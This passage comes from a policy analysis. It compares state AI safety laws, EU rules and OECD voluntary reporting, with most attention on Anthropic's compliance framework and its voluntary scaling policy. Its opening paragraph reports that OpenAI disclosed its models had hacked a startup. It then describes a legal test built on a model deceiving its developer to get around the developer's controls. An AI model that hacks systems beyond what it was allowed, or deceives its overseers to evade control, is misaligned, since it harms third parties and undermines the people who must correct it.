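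The state laws' definition also leaves out some serious incidents. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked a startup, only California's law was in force. Under that law, a hack that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage qualifies only if the model also deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

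### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has begun to separate what the law requires from what it thinks a developer should do. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

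The two documents cover different risks. According to Anthropic's summary, the compliance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, including AI development. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, but the EU regime covers it, so Anthropic probably wrote the compliance framework with both regimes in mind.

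The division between Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy also affects which promises a government can enforce. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the published framework, and Anthropic must give reasons when it materially changes that document. The requirement to give reasons probably does not apply to the voluntary policy, which Anthropic updated in February 2026, but the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk does.

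Anthropic's website links both its compliance framework and its voluntary policy to the Hiroshima Code. If the company's OECD report cites one of them, readers need to check which, because a promise in the compliance framework has legal force in California, while a similar promise in the voluntary policy may not.

Anthropic's other publications contain more information about its models than its 2025 OECD report did. Besides system cards, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, subject to outside review, on whether it should continue developing and deploying its models. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The same system card can therefore be a voluntary publication, a legal filing and a document linked from an OECD report.

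Security during external testing is the only topic on Anthropic's commitments page that is linked to the Hiroshima Code alone. Anthropic writes that it protects models with two-party controls and multifactor authentication, and that outside evaluators work through an interface that, when eligible, does not store their content. The Code may have helped bring out this useful information, but it is a small part of the page, and the link does not show that Anthropic introduced these controls because of the Code.

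Anthropic also does not treat voluntary reporting as a substitute for law. Its *Policy* argues that companies should have to publish catastrophic risk evaluations and summaries of their safety tests. The company supported all three state laws and the EU code, and considers transparency alone insufficient against the most serious risks.

### What the OECD reports still add

The argument that the questionnaire duplicates EU rules is based mainly on the CeSIA comparison on the OECD's website, in which a little under half of the questions at least partly matched EU requirements. About a fifth have no EU counterpart. Even where the questions match, a company's OECD report can make public information that the company would otherwise send only to the regulator.

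EU law may also have shaped the reports from the first round. Hersey called that round's emphasis on EU legislation a hint of a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules elsewhere because they have to meet them in Europe anyway. Most of the large American developers reported in April 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August, so any influence on them must have come from preparing for the law, as Microsoft described doing. A company's reference to EU law in a voluntary report is weak evidence that the law changed its practices.

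The questionnaire's clearer advantage is its breadth. It covers content labels, research spending and projects in areas such as health and climate, which the three state laws leave out. It also reaches far more kinds of organisation. Of the 35 that had reported in 2026 by the end of November, probably only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft count as large frontier developers under state law. SB 53 will not help a bank choose between two smaller suppliers, but the bank may find both on the OECD register.

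The questionnaire adds little on training data beyond what the law already requires. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and the EU requires a public summary. The large American developers' 2025 answers to the OECD on the subject were vague.

The OECD report gives governments without such laws a common set of questions that they can also put to their own companies. It helps them less in learning about American frontier models, because the frameworks and model reports that California requires are on public websites. Officials in any Friends Group country can read them there without waiting for an OECD report.

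These governments cannot read the confidential incident reports. California may pass them to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. These might include foreign governments, but the act gives them no right to ask for the reports. Japan could therefore be the last to learn of a dangerous failure in a model that its companies use. In October 2026, the G7 ministers discussed sharing information about such incidents. A channel for doing so would add more to existing law than another public description of how companies handle incidents.
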